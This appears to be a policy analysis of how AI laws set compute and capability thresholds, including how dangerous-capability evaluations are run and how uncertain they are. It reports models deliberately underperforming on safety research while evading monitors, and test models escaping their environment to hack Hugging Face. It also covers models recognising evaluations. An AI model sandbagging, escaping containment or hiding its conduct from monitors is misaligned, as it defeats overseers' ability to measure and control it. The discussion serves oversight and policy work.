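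Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems, but researchers outside the large companies can afford only small ones. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of public recipes and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 44 over six years, or only 1.9 a year.

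Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, so the result may not hold for larger ones. Some improvements save more compute at larger scales. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. But Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor data as well as good.

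Scale matters to legislators because a small company may not get the efficiency gains that a leading company measures. If a method helps only in very large training runs, a start-up limited to 10^23 operations will not catch up as fast as the tenfold rate implies. But almost all the evidence that Epoch AI reviews suggests that the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year. Even if it only halved each year, it would fall from California's threshold to the EU's in a little over three years.

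### What the training stages contribute

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models, meaning how badly they predict unseen text before any later training. Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast.

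This does not prove that efficiency is accelerating, because a company can also lower its loss by using more compute. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI fixed a problem that had kept it from scaling up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained larger models. On this account, compute explains part of the break in the trend. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI also admits its test sample is small.

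The flat part of the curve matters more to a regulator. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pre-training loss, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

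California and the EU both include the operations used for reinforcement learning in their compute totals. But the same number of operations can produce very different gains depending on where in training a developer uses them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models.

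OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that companies use loss as a shared measure for pacing AI development. Unlike a compute count, loss would reflect better algorithms. However, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Under a limit on loss, GPT-4o and o3 would therefore have counted as nearly the same model, and companies would have a reason to shift effort to reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover.

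### Computing more at the time of use

Developers and users can also make a trained model more capable by letting it use more compute when it answers. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning before answering, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Neither method changes the model's weights, so neither adds to its training compute.

Suppose a model finds a way into a computer network in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. All 50 attempts take about 10^18 operations for a model with 200 billion parameters that writes 50,000 tokens per attempt. Training such a model on 10 trillion tokens takes more than ten million times as many operations.

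Repetition works well here because the attacker can see at once whether an attempt has succeeded. It helps less with growing a virus, since someone has to test each set of instructions in a laboratory. It also helps less if the attempts are not independent, because a model that makes a mistake on a problem will often make the same mistake again.

*Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a model with that hundredfold advantage would be below both legal thresholds. Models probably differ in how much they gain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note suggesting that some models make better use of extra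 output than others. That could explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 while general capability indices did not.

Adding inference compute to the legal total would create new problems. A developer knows roughly how many operations training will take, but inference depends on how many people use the model and what they ask of it. A 200-billion-parameter chatbot that wrote a trillion tokens a day would use 10^26 operations in about eight months, even if it were harmless, while a dangerous model with one user might never come close to that total. *Beyond Training* adds that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run. It makes more sense to test what a model can do with ample compute than to add up how much its users have used.

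### Leading models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some considerably fewer. The models below 10^26 included some that had advanced the frontier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute, and that much of the recent improvement in AI has come from better algorithms.

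McCandlish did not name the models, give their totals or explain how Anthropic had counted. If Anthropic left out the computation its models used to generate practice attempts during reinforcement learning, a model recorded at 7 × 10^25 might exceed 10^26 under a method that included it. "Most" implies that some models were above 10^26, and one is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer in California. The company would still need a safety framework, but it would not have to publish a report when it released a model below 10^26, even if that model was the best in the world.

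Anthropic was campaigning for a lower threshold when it released this information, so it had a reason to publicise it. But the disclosure also gives competitors a clue about Anthropic's efficiency. McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

METR's findings fit his account. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an 11-week investigation in which METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal performance data and training compute. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The size of the increase is much less certain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the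 analysis, and falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The disclosure suggests that some of the leading models may have been smaller than outsiders assumed, which could be another reason why CSIS's May count of models above 10^26 was so far below the forecasts.

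Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned in October that efficiency gains could allow more capable and riskier models to fall below California's threshold. If two companies now build equally capable models, one with 2 × 10^26 operations and the other with 6 × 10^25, California treats only the first as a frontier model, even though no difference in danger justifies this.

### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face hack

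In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the hack. California's law did not require it to, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Under SB 53, a developer has to report an event only if the model is above the compute threshold and the event is a "critical safety incident". Accounts differ on which condition was not met. McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's position that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. "Reporting threshold" could mean the model's training compute, but it more naturally means the seriousness of the event.

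SB 53's definition of an incident was probably enough by itself to exclude the hack. The law covers theft of a frontier model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control only if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but the news accounts describe a security breach, not deaths or damage on the scale the law requires for a catastrophic risk.

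The remaining category is harder to rule out. It covers a frontier model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that escapes from a test environment has arguably subverted its developer's controls, but a regulator would still have to show that the model escaped by deceiving OpenAI and that the escape showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

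The compute threshold may also have been an obstacle, but McCandlish's statement is weak evidence for it. Whether the models were under 10^26 depends on OpenAI's training totals, and he acknowledged that Anthropic does not have other developers' training data. The definition of an incident would most likely have excluded the hack regardless of the models' compute. If so, lowering the threshold without changing the definition would not make a company report a similar break-in.

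OpenAI's own proposal, published in August, focuses on the definition of a serious incident. It would require developers to watch frontier models for such incidents during training and evaluation. As Constantin describes it, an incident would mean conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face hack would qualify even though nobody was hurt. But the proposed wording might not cover a model that entered a hospital's network and shut down equipment without exposing records. The proposal also applies only to frontier models, so a model below the compute threshold would still be exempt.

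Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans in September. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting review appeared on 18 November. Its main recommendations include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Compared with a new compute threshold, wider reporting would more directly address the gap that the hack exposed. The review also recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, which would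 make the threshold for frontier models less important.

### From 10^26 to 10^25

Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for models from large developers.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a threshold of 10^25 operations on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) paraphrases him as arguing that the rules would also cover less capable models, because leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times as many. He also argued that smaller firms would find the costs harder to bear than large laboratories would, which could give the large laboratories an advantage.

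The cost argument has some force. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a company could cross a 10^25 threshold for about $7 million, and a risk assessment for a model a tenth the size does not cost a tenth as much to write. But the burden depends on which duties apply. In California, a company with revenue of $500 million or less has only the basic duties, so lowering the compute threshold while keeping the revenue test would mostly add reports for small developers. Anthropic's proposal also applies only to large developers. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a law that requires audits and detailed safety frameworks from every developer above 10^25.

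His comparison with 10^27 is less persuasive. If some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a threshold of 10^25 is less than ten times below them. A threshold can also be far below the largest training runs without being low in terms of ability. If efficiency triples each year, training with 10^25 operations in late 2026 would achieve as much as training with 2.7 × 10^26 did in late 2023, when President Biden's order set the original 10^26 threshold. The new threshold would then be more lenient than the original was when it was set. If efficiency only doubles each year, the equivalent is 8 × 10^25, and the new threshold would be slightly stricter.

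A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25, place independent evaluators inside companies, strengthen enforcement and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects its authors to fix some technical problems. Congress could block it by passing the draft Great American AI Act, which keeps the 10^26 line and would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). Nobody has formally introduced that draft.

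Cutting the threshold tenfold, to 10^25, would have added around fifteen models to the three above 10^26 in CSIS's May count. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that it would have added more, including some of the most capable models available. The lower threshold would therefore fix a serious gap in coverage. It would also cover new models that are well behind the leaders but took a lot of computation to train because their developers used older methods or poorer data.

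How long the correction would last depends on how fast efficiency improves. California statutes usually take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, so if AB 1 passes in 2027, it will probably apply from January 2028. An ability that takes 10^26 operations to train in December 2026 would by then take about 3 × 10^25 at the threefold rate, still well above the new threshold. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, it would take about 8 × 10^24, so on the day the law took effect, a developer could already train a model with that ability without being covered.

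If the tenfold rate continued, a legislature would have to lower the threshold to about 10^23 by the end of 2029 to keep covering models with that ability. A training run of that size would cost about $70,000 at 2024 prices, which many university laboratories could afford.

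## Capability thresholds and the judgement in evaluations

If training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, the obvious alternative is to test the model's abilities directly. A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, that triggers safeguards once a model has it. By February 2025, companies used this kind of threshold more than any other in their safety frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum. But to find out whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a company has to decide who counts as an amateur, how much help is too much, and what task to test in place of making a real weapon.

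### One danger, three wordings

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) each have a threshold for models that could help relatively unskilled people make biological or chemical weapons. Google's threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three, and the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise it.

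| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High" level) | Google ("uplift level 1") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| What they could then do | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Create a known threat | Cause harm in "reference scenarios" |
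| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift" |
| Compared with what | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Scale of harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe scale", with no figure |

These differences matter in borderline cases. A model that can coach someone through growing a known pathogen, but can't help them spread it, crosses OpenAI's threshold but arguably not Anthropic's, which includes deploying the pathogen. A virologist with a doctorate and no money is too expert to count as a novice under OpenAI's threshold but counts as low-resourced under Google's. A millionaire with a chemistry degree counts as a novice for OpenAI but has too much money to count as low-resourced for Google.

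Most of the judgement lies in interpreting "significantly" and "meaningful". To measure either, a company would have to specify a group of people, a task, a time limit, a budget and an amount of improvement. For example, it might say that a model crosses the threshold if at least 15% of science graduates complete a given set of laboratory steps within eight weeks with its help, up from 5% without it. The company would also have to choose whether to measure improvement as a ratio or a difference. A model that raises the success rate from 1% to 5% multiplies it by five and adds 40 successes per 1,000 people, while one that raises it from 50% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.2 but adds 100. None of the three frameworks specifies which of these is the more significant help.

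The other phrases need numbers too. "Serious potential" needs a probability, and "severe scale" needs a death toll, which OpenAI gives but Google doesn't. "Basic technical background" is probably the easiest to define, using a list of degrees and a limit on laboratory experience. "Reference scenarios" could be checked if Google published them, but a detailed list might help an attacker.

The baselines are less precise than they look. Comparing a model with the tools of 2021, or with no generative AI at all, stops a company from counting its rivals' latest models as part of the baseline. But it is hard to recreate those conditions for a control group when search engines now show AI-written answers. When Google later decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may still consider whether other public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards.

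Applying a numerical threshold still requires judgement, as Anthropic has found with its threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic revised this wording in April 2026 and again in July to clarify that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. It acknowledges in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks has accelerated range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so some are below a doubling and others above it.

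### From a threat to a verdict

A company testing whether its new model crosses OpenAI's biological threshold begins with a threat scenario, which describes who might attack, with what, and where they would get stuck. Evaluators who think the main obstacle is obtaining materials will test whether the model can plan purchases, while those who think it is a lack of laboratory skill will test whether the model can explain why an experiment failed. A model can be good at one and poor at the other, so the choice of scenario can determine the result. Google derives its critical levels from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them, so paths it did not foresee go untested.

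Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so evaluators choose stand-in tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at the life sciences, lists eight tests under its biological and chemical heading. They include open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, troubleshooting in virology, and predicting whether altered versions of a virus shell will still package DNA. Each measures something that a weapon-maker might need. Experts can only guess how far success on these tests carries over to building a weapon, and a written test can't show whether a beginner would contaminate a cell culture.

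Results also depend on elicitation, the effort made to bring out a model's full ability. Evaluators can give the model tools, let it reason for longer, train it on similar tasks, or allow it several attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Allowing ten attempts instead of one would therefore move the model from below a 60% threshold to above it.

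Repeated attempts improve a model's score less when it keeps making the same mistakes, so evaluators have to run the attempts instead of calculating the result. They also have to decide which scoring rule best matches the threat, since someone growing a virus cannot check ten attempts as quickly as someone breaking into a network.

Evaluators also need a human comparison group to interpret a score. They could compare the model with experts, which shows whether it matches their knowledge. Or they could compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet, which is much closer to OpenAI's wording but takes far more time and money. The model might outscore every expert on a written test and still be little help to a novice who does not know what to ask it.

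Then the evaluators set a pass mark and compare the score with it. If a model passes 28 of 50 tasks, its score is 56%. Those 50 tasks are only a sample of the tasks that the evaluators could have set, and the usual formula gives the uncertainty:

0.56 ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 50) = 0.56 ± 0.14

For a model that scores 56% on 50 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%. This includes the pass mark of 60%, so the test can't establish whether the model is above or below it. To separate 56% from 60% with the same confidence, the evaluators would need about 590 tasks, and good tasks in specialised virology are slow and expensive to write. The formula also understates the uncertainty because it treats the tasks as independent and as a fair sample. If ten of the 50 tasks concern the same procedure, they provide less information than 50 independent tasks would.

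Finally, someone has to interpret the result alongside everything else the company knows, such as how quickly scores are rising, what outside experts found and how the model behaved in use. Google says that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and sets "alert thresholds" slightly before each critical level, in case a model crosses the level before the next full assessment. Anthropic once aimed for a fixed margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute between the tested model and the danger point. It dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not advanced enough to predict confidently how large the margin should be.

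### Different testers, different scores

Results on the same benchmark can depend heavily on who runs the test. InterCode-CTF is a set of hacking exercises in which the player breaks into a program to find hidden text. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), by researchers at Palisade Research, reports solving 95% of them using only good prompting, ordinary tools and several attempts. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. The teams used different models, so elicitation does not explain the whole gap. Still, someone who had seen only the 29% result could have concluded that language models were far from mastering the exercises.

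Companies can also miss simple techniques in their own tests. Anthropic's running history of its policy (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of the company's evaluations had left out basic methods, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

It is hard to say how much effort evaluators should put into eliciting a model's capabilities. Anthropic's first policy mentioned spending 1% of compute on elicitation. The October 2024 version instead asked evaluators to match the effort expected of potential attackers, which is more sensible but depends on the attacker they have in mind. A lone chatbot user can only write clever prompts, while someone who has stolen the weights, or downloaded them legally, can retrain the model and remove its refusals. Two honest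 evaluators should therefore get different scores from the same model if one imagines the first attacker and the other imagines the second.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to test the model itself or the product with its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the model released as GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. A capability test of a version that refuses this often would mostly measure its safeguards. OpenAI therefore reported hacking scores for the version it offers to approved security workers instead of the default one. Those scores are suited to deciding whether the model needs safeguards, but not to estimating what an ordinary customer can do with it.

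The setting makes at least as much difference when the test involves people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 novices, run from June to August 2025. One group could use language models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

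In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of the other group, or roughly four people and five people. The most notable difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

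Readers could reasonably disagree about whether the models gave meaningful help, because the main result showed none but the range includes a doubling. When so few people finish the whole workflow, a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. By a rough calculation, it would have failed to detect a true increase in completion from 6% to 12% about three times in four. The models are also more than a year old, so the trial is weak evidence of what those of December 2026 could add.

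A test on paper from the same year gave a very different impression. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes a smaller trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only score. Anthropic reported an error of 13 points for both the internet-only and Opus 4 scores. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

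The two trials used different models and measured different things, so they do not contradict each other. A language model can plausibly improve a plan far more than it improves a beginner's laboratory work. But a company that ran only the planning trial would be much more worried than one that ran only the laboratory trial, and both companies could defend their choice of test.

### When a model recognises the test

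Capability evaluations depend on the model doing its best. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from ordinary use, with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, as when the model holds back, which evaluators call sandbagging.

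There is now evidence of a leading model doing less than it could. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's work on matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. It did not say it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The gap was associated with ethical doubts about the work and grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

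These were research tasks, so the finding does not show that Astra conceals an ability to help with weapons. It does make a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model does worse on tasks that raise ethical doubts, it is likely to do worse on tests about pathogens. If the pass mark had been 15%, whether Astra passed would have depended on how the task was described.

In this situation, OpenAI's framework requires evaluators either to find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored. The second option can change a result substantially. If evaluators feared that the 56% model above was sandbagging as much as Astra did, they would multiply its score by 1.6 and get about 90%. But there is little reason to think that a ratio from coding tasks applies to virology, and the framework gives no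 method for choosing a better one.

### Tests that stop telling models apart

A benchmark is informative only while models get some questions right and others wrong. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% when it launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026), and Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Two models that score 97% and 98% may differ greatly in ability, but this test can no longer measure the difference. A law that set its threshold at 50% on Tier 4 in 2025 would have selected exceptional models at first, but would now select any model that can reach 50% on a test the best models have almost completely solved.

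Saturation is a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because most of these tests are easier than the real task. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing viruses is unlikely to guide anyone through making a weapon, so failing an easy test is good evidence that a model is safe. Passing is only weak evidence of danger, since making a weapon requires much more. Once models pass all the easy tests, a company can no longer use the results as a reason to think they are safe, but it still doesn't have good evidence that they are dangerous.

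OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The perfect score could not show how far the model's ability exceeded the test, and OpenAI was also concerned that the training data might have included material on those flaws. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke through both. The threshold's wording concerns unknown flaws in well-protected systems, so the expert assessments match it much more closely than the benchmark does, but they are harder for another team to repeat.

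Making tests harder takes more of skilled people's time. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. If that growth continued, evaluators would need tasks of about 270 hours by late 2027 to find the point where models fail half the time. Each task would take a skilled person nearly seven working weeks, and a fair comparison needs several people for each task.

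The models METR evaluated already match or beat the skilled people it tested on most coding and optimisation tasks with checkable answers. The remaining tasks are hard to score, such as judging whether a piece of research is good, and models are improving on those as well. Evaluations therefore depend more on the evaluator's opinion just as the models approach the abilities that matter most.

Rapid progress also makes evaluation results go out of date sooner. Anthropic plans to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. At the pace METR reports, time horizons would roughly triple in six months, so Anthropic's policy requires an additional analysis whenever the company releases a significantly more capable model.

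### Acting when nobody can rule the ability out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, known as ASL-3. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its biological threshold, although it had not established that the model had. The planning trial was part of the evidence. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 was safely below the threshold but that Opus 4 was too close to be sure. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, and stronger protection against theft of the weights.

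OpenAI has since done the same for hacking. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. It restricted the networks and tools the model could use, monitored everything the model did as an agent, and paused work that did not meet the new security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later.

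The precaution proved right for Astra, since later evidence confirmed the suspicion. Whether it was right for Opus 4 is less clear. The laboratory trial suggests that models of that period gave beginners at most modest practical help, but it did not test weapon-making and its estimates had wide uncertainty.

The policy behind both decisions places the burden of proof on the developer, so a model counts as dangerous until tests show that it is not. The opposite rule would treat a model as safe until someone shows that it is dangerous. The 50-task test, with its pass mark of 60%, can make the choice between these rules exact.

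| Tasks passed | Developer must show the model is below the mark | Regulator must show it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 23 or fewer | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 24 to 36 | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| 37 or more | Safeguards | Safeguards |

For results from 24 to 36, the 95% interval includes the pass mark. The model that scored 28 is in this range, so its class depends entirely on whether the regulator must prove that it has the capability or the developer must prove that it doesn't. More tasks would narrow the range, which gives whoever has the burden of proof a reason to test well. Small, inconclusive tests help the developer if the regulator has the burden, but hurt the developer otherwise. In general, the developer should carry the burden because it has the model, the training records and the best chance of finding out what the model can do.

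The objection is that a developer cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. A determined critic can always imagine one more prompt or tool that would have brought it out, and a small company cannot afford to answer every critic. The standard therefore has to be one that a harmless model can meet. If a model fails the easy prerequisite tasks under reasonable elicitation, that should be enough to meet it. Anthropic's policy makes a similar point about cost and adds that whoever decides which developers must supply a risk analysis should try to spare smaller developers.

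How likely a dangerous ability must be to justify a safeguard also depends on the safeguard's cost. If there is a 5% chance that a model has the ability, and a safeguard would fully prevent the resulting harm, the safeguard is worth having whenever the expected harm from an unguarded model with that ability is more than 20 times the safeguard's cost. A filter on questions about pathogens easily meets that test if the harm is a pandemic. A halt to all further training costs far more, so justifying it requires a higher probability or a worse harm. OpenAI's framework calls for such a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so a doubtful classification at that level has much greater consequences than one at the level below.

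Even filters have drawbacks. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. The people affected can fairly complain if a "cannot rule out" classification becomes permanent because nobody rechecks it. A company that classifies a model as a precaution should say what evidence would reverse the decision, and later announce whether it found that evidence.

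What a company does after a model crosses a threshold has also become less fixed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an outside research institute, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit Anthropic to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. That may be true, but under the new version, two people who agree that a model has crossed the threshold may still not know what must happen next.

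### Judgement that others can check

The need for judgement does not make capability thresholds arbitrary, because some cases are clear. A model that fails every prerequisite is below the threshold on any sensible reading, and one that designs working attacks on well-protected systems without help is above OpenAI's threshold. A verdict becomes arbitrary when the same evidence could have led to the opposite verdict and nobody has to explain the choice. Several practices make that less likely, though each has drawbacks.

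Evaluators can publish their protocol before they run the test, stating the scenario, the number of attempts, the tools, the elicitation budget, the comparison group, the pass mark and how they will treat results in the uncertain range. A company that has committed to ten attempts can't switch to one after seeing the score. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not detail its capability evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell from it what result would count as crossing a threshold.

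In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance because predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and because its most accurate tests changed often. These are good reasons not to write tests into a policy that will last for years, but weaker reasons not to write down a protocol for one model a week before testing it. The test questions may have to stay secret so that they do not end up in training data or help an attacker, but an outside body could hold a copy.

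Having several independent teams test the same model also helps. If each of three teams puts a model in the wrong class 20% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong only about 10% of the time. The gain shrinks if the teams share the same tasks or the same assumptions about attackers, so each team should choose its own. When the teams disagree, their reasons are often more useful than the majority result, since one team may have found a prompt that the others missed.

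So far the companies mostly judge themselves. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, welcomes the latest changes but finds that Google still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires an outside review only in certain cases, such as when important parts are redacted from a report on a model that can automate AI research. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company will ask them to publish their disagreements. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews.

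OpenAI began a trial of its own in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will work inside the company under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This work is valuable, particularly given the finding on covert underperformance, but it is separate from deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

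The easiest improvement is for evaluators to state their uncertainty. A regulator learns almost nothing from "below the threshold". Evaluators could usefully report, for example, that the model passed 28 of 50 tasks with one attempt each and no extra training, and that the 95% interval is 42% to 70%. They should also report that a persistent attacker would probably do better, and how likely they think it is that the model has the ability. People could then debate how much doubt to tolerate without also disputing what the test found. A regulator who had decided that the developer must show a model to be below the threshold could apply that rule to this result, and would require the safeguards.

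## Legal definitions that combine several tests

An accurate test can still make a bad legal definition. If a developer learns only after months of training and testing that the law covers its model, the developer can no longer follow rules about how to train it. And if the developer and the regulator disagree about whether the law applies, a judge has to be able to decide. Legislators therefore often combine tests, for example by pairing a number that developers know early with a measure of ability that is closer to the real concern. Which models the law covers then depends heavily on whether a model must meet all the tests or only one.

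### What a definition needs besides accuracy

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that an uncertain definition can lead a cautious company to follow rules that do not apply to it and a less cautious one to break the law without realising it. Both may end up in court over the meaning of a phrase.

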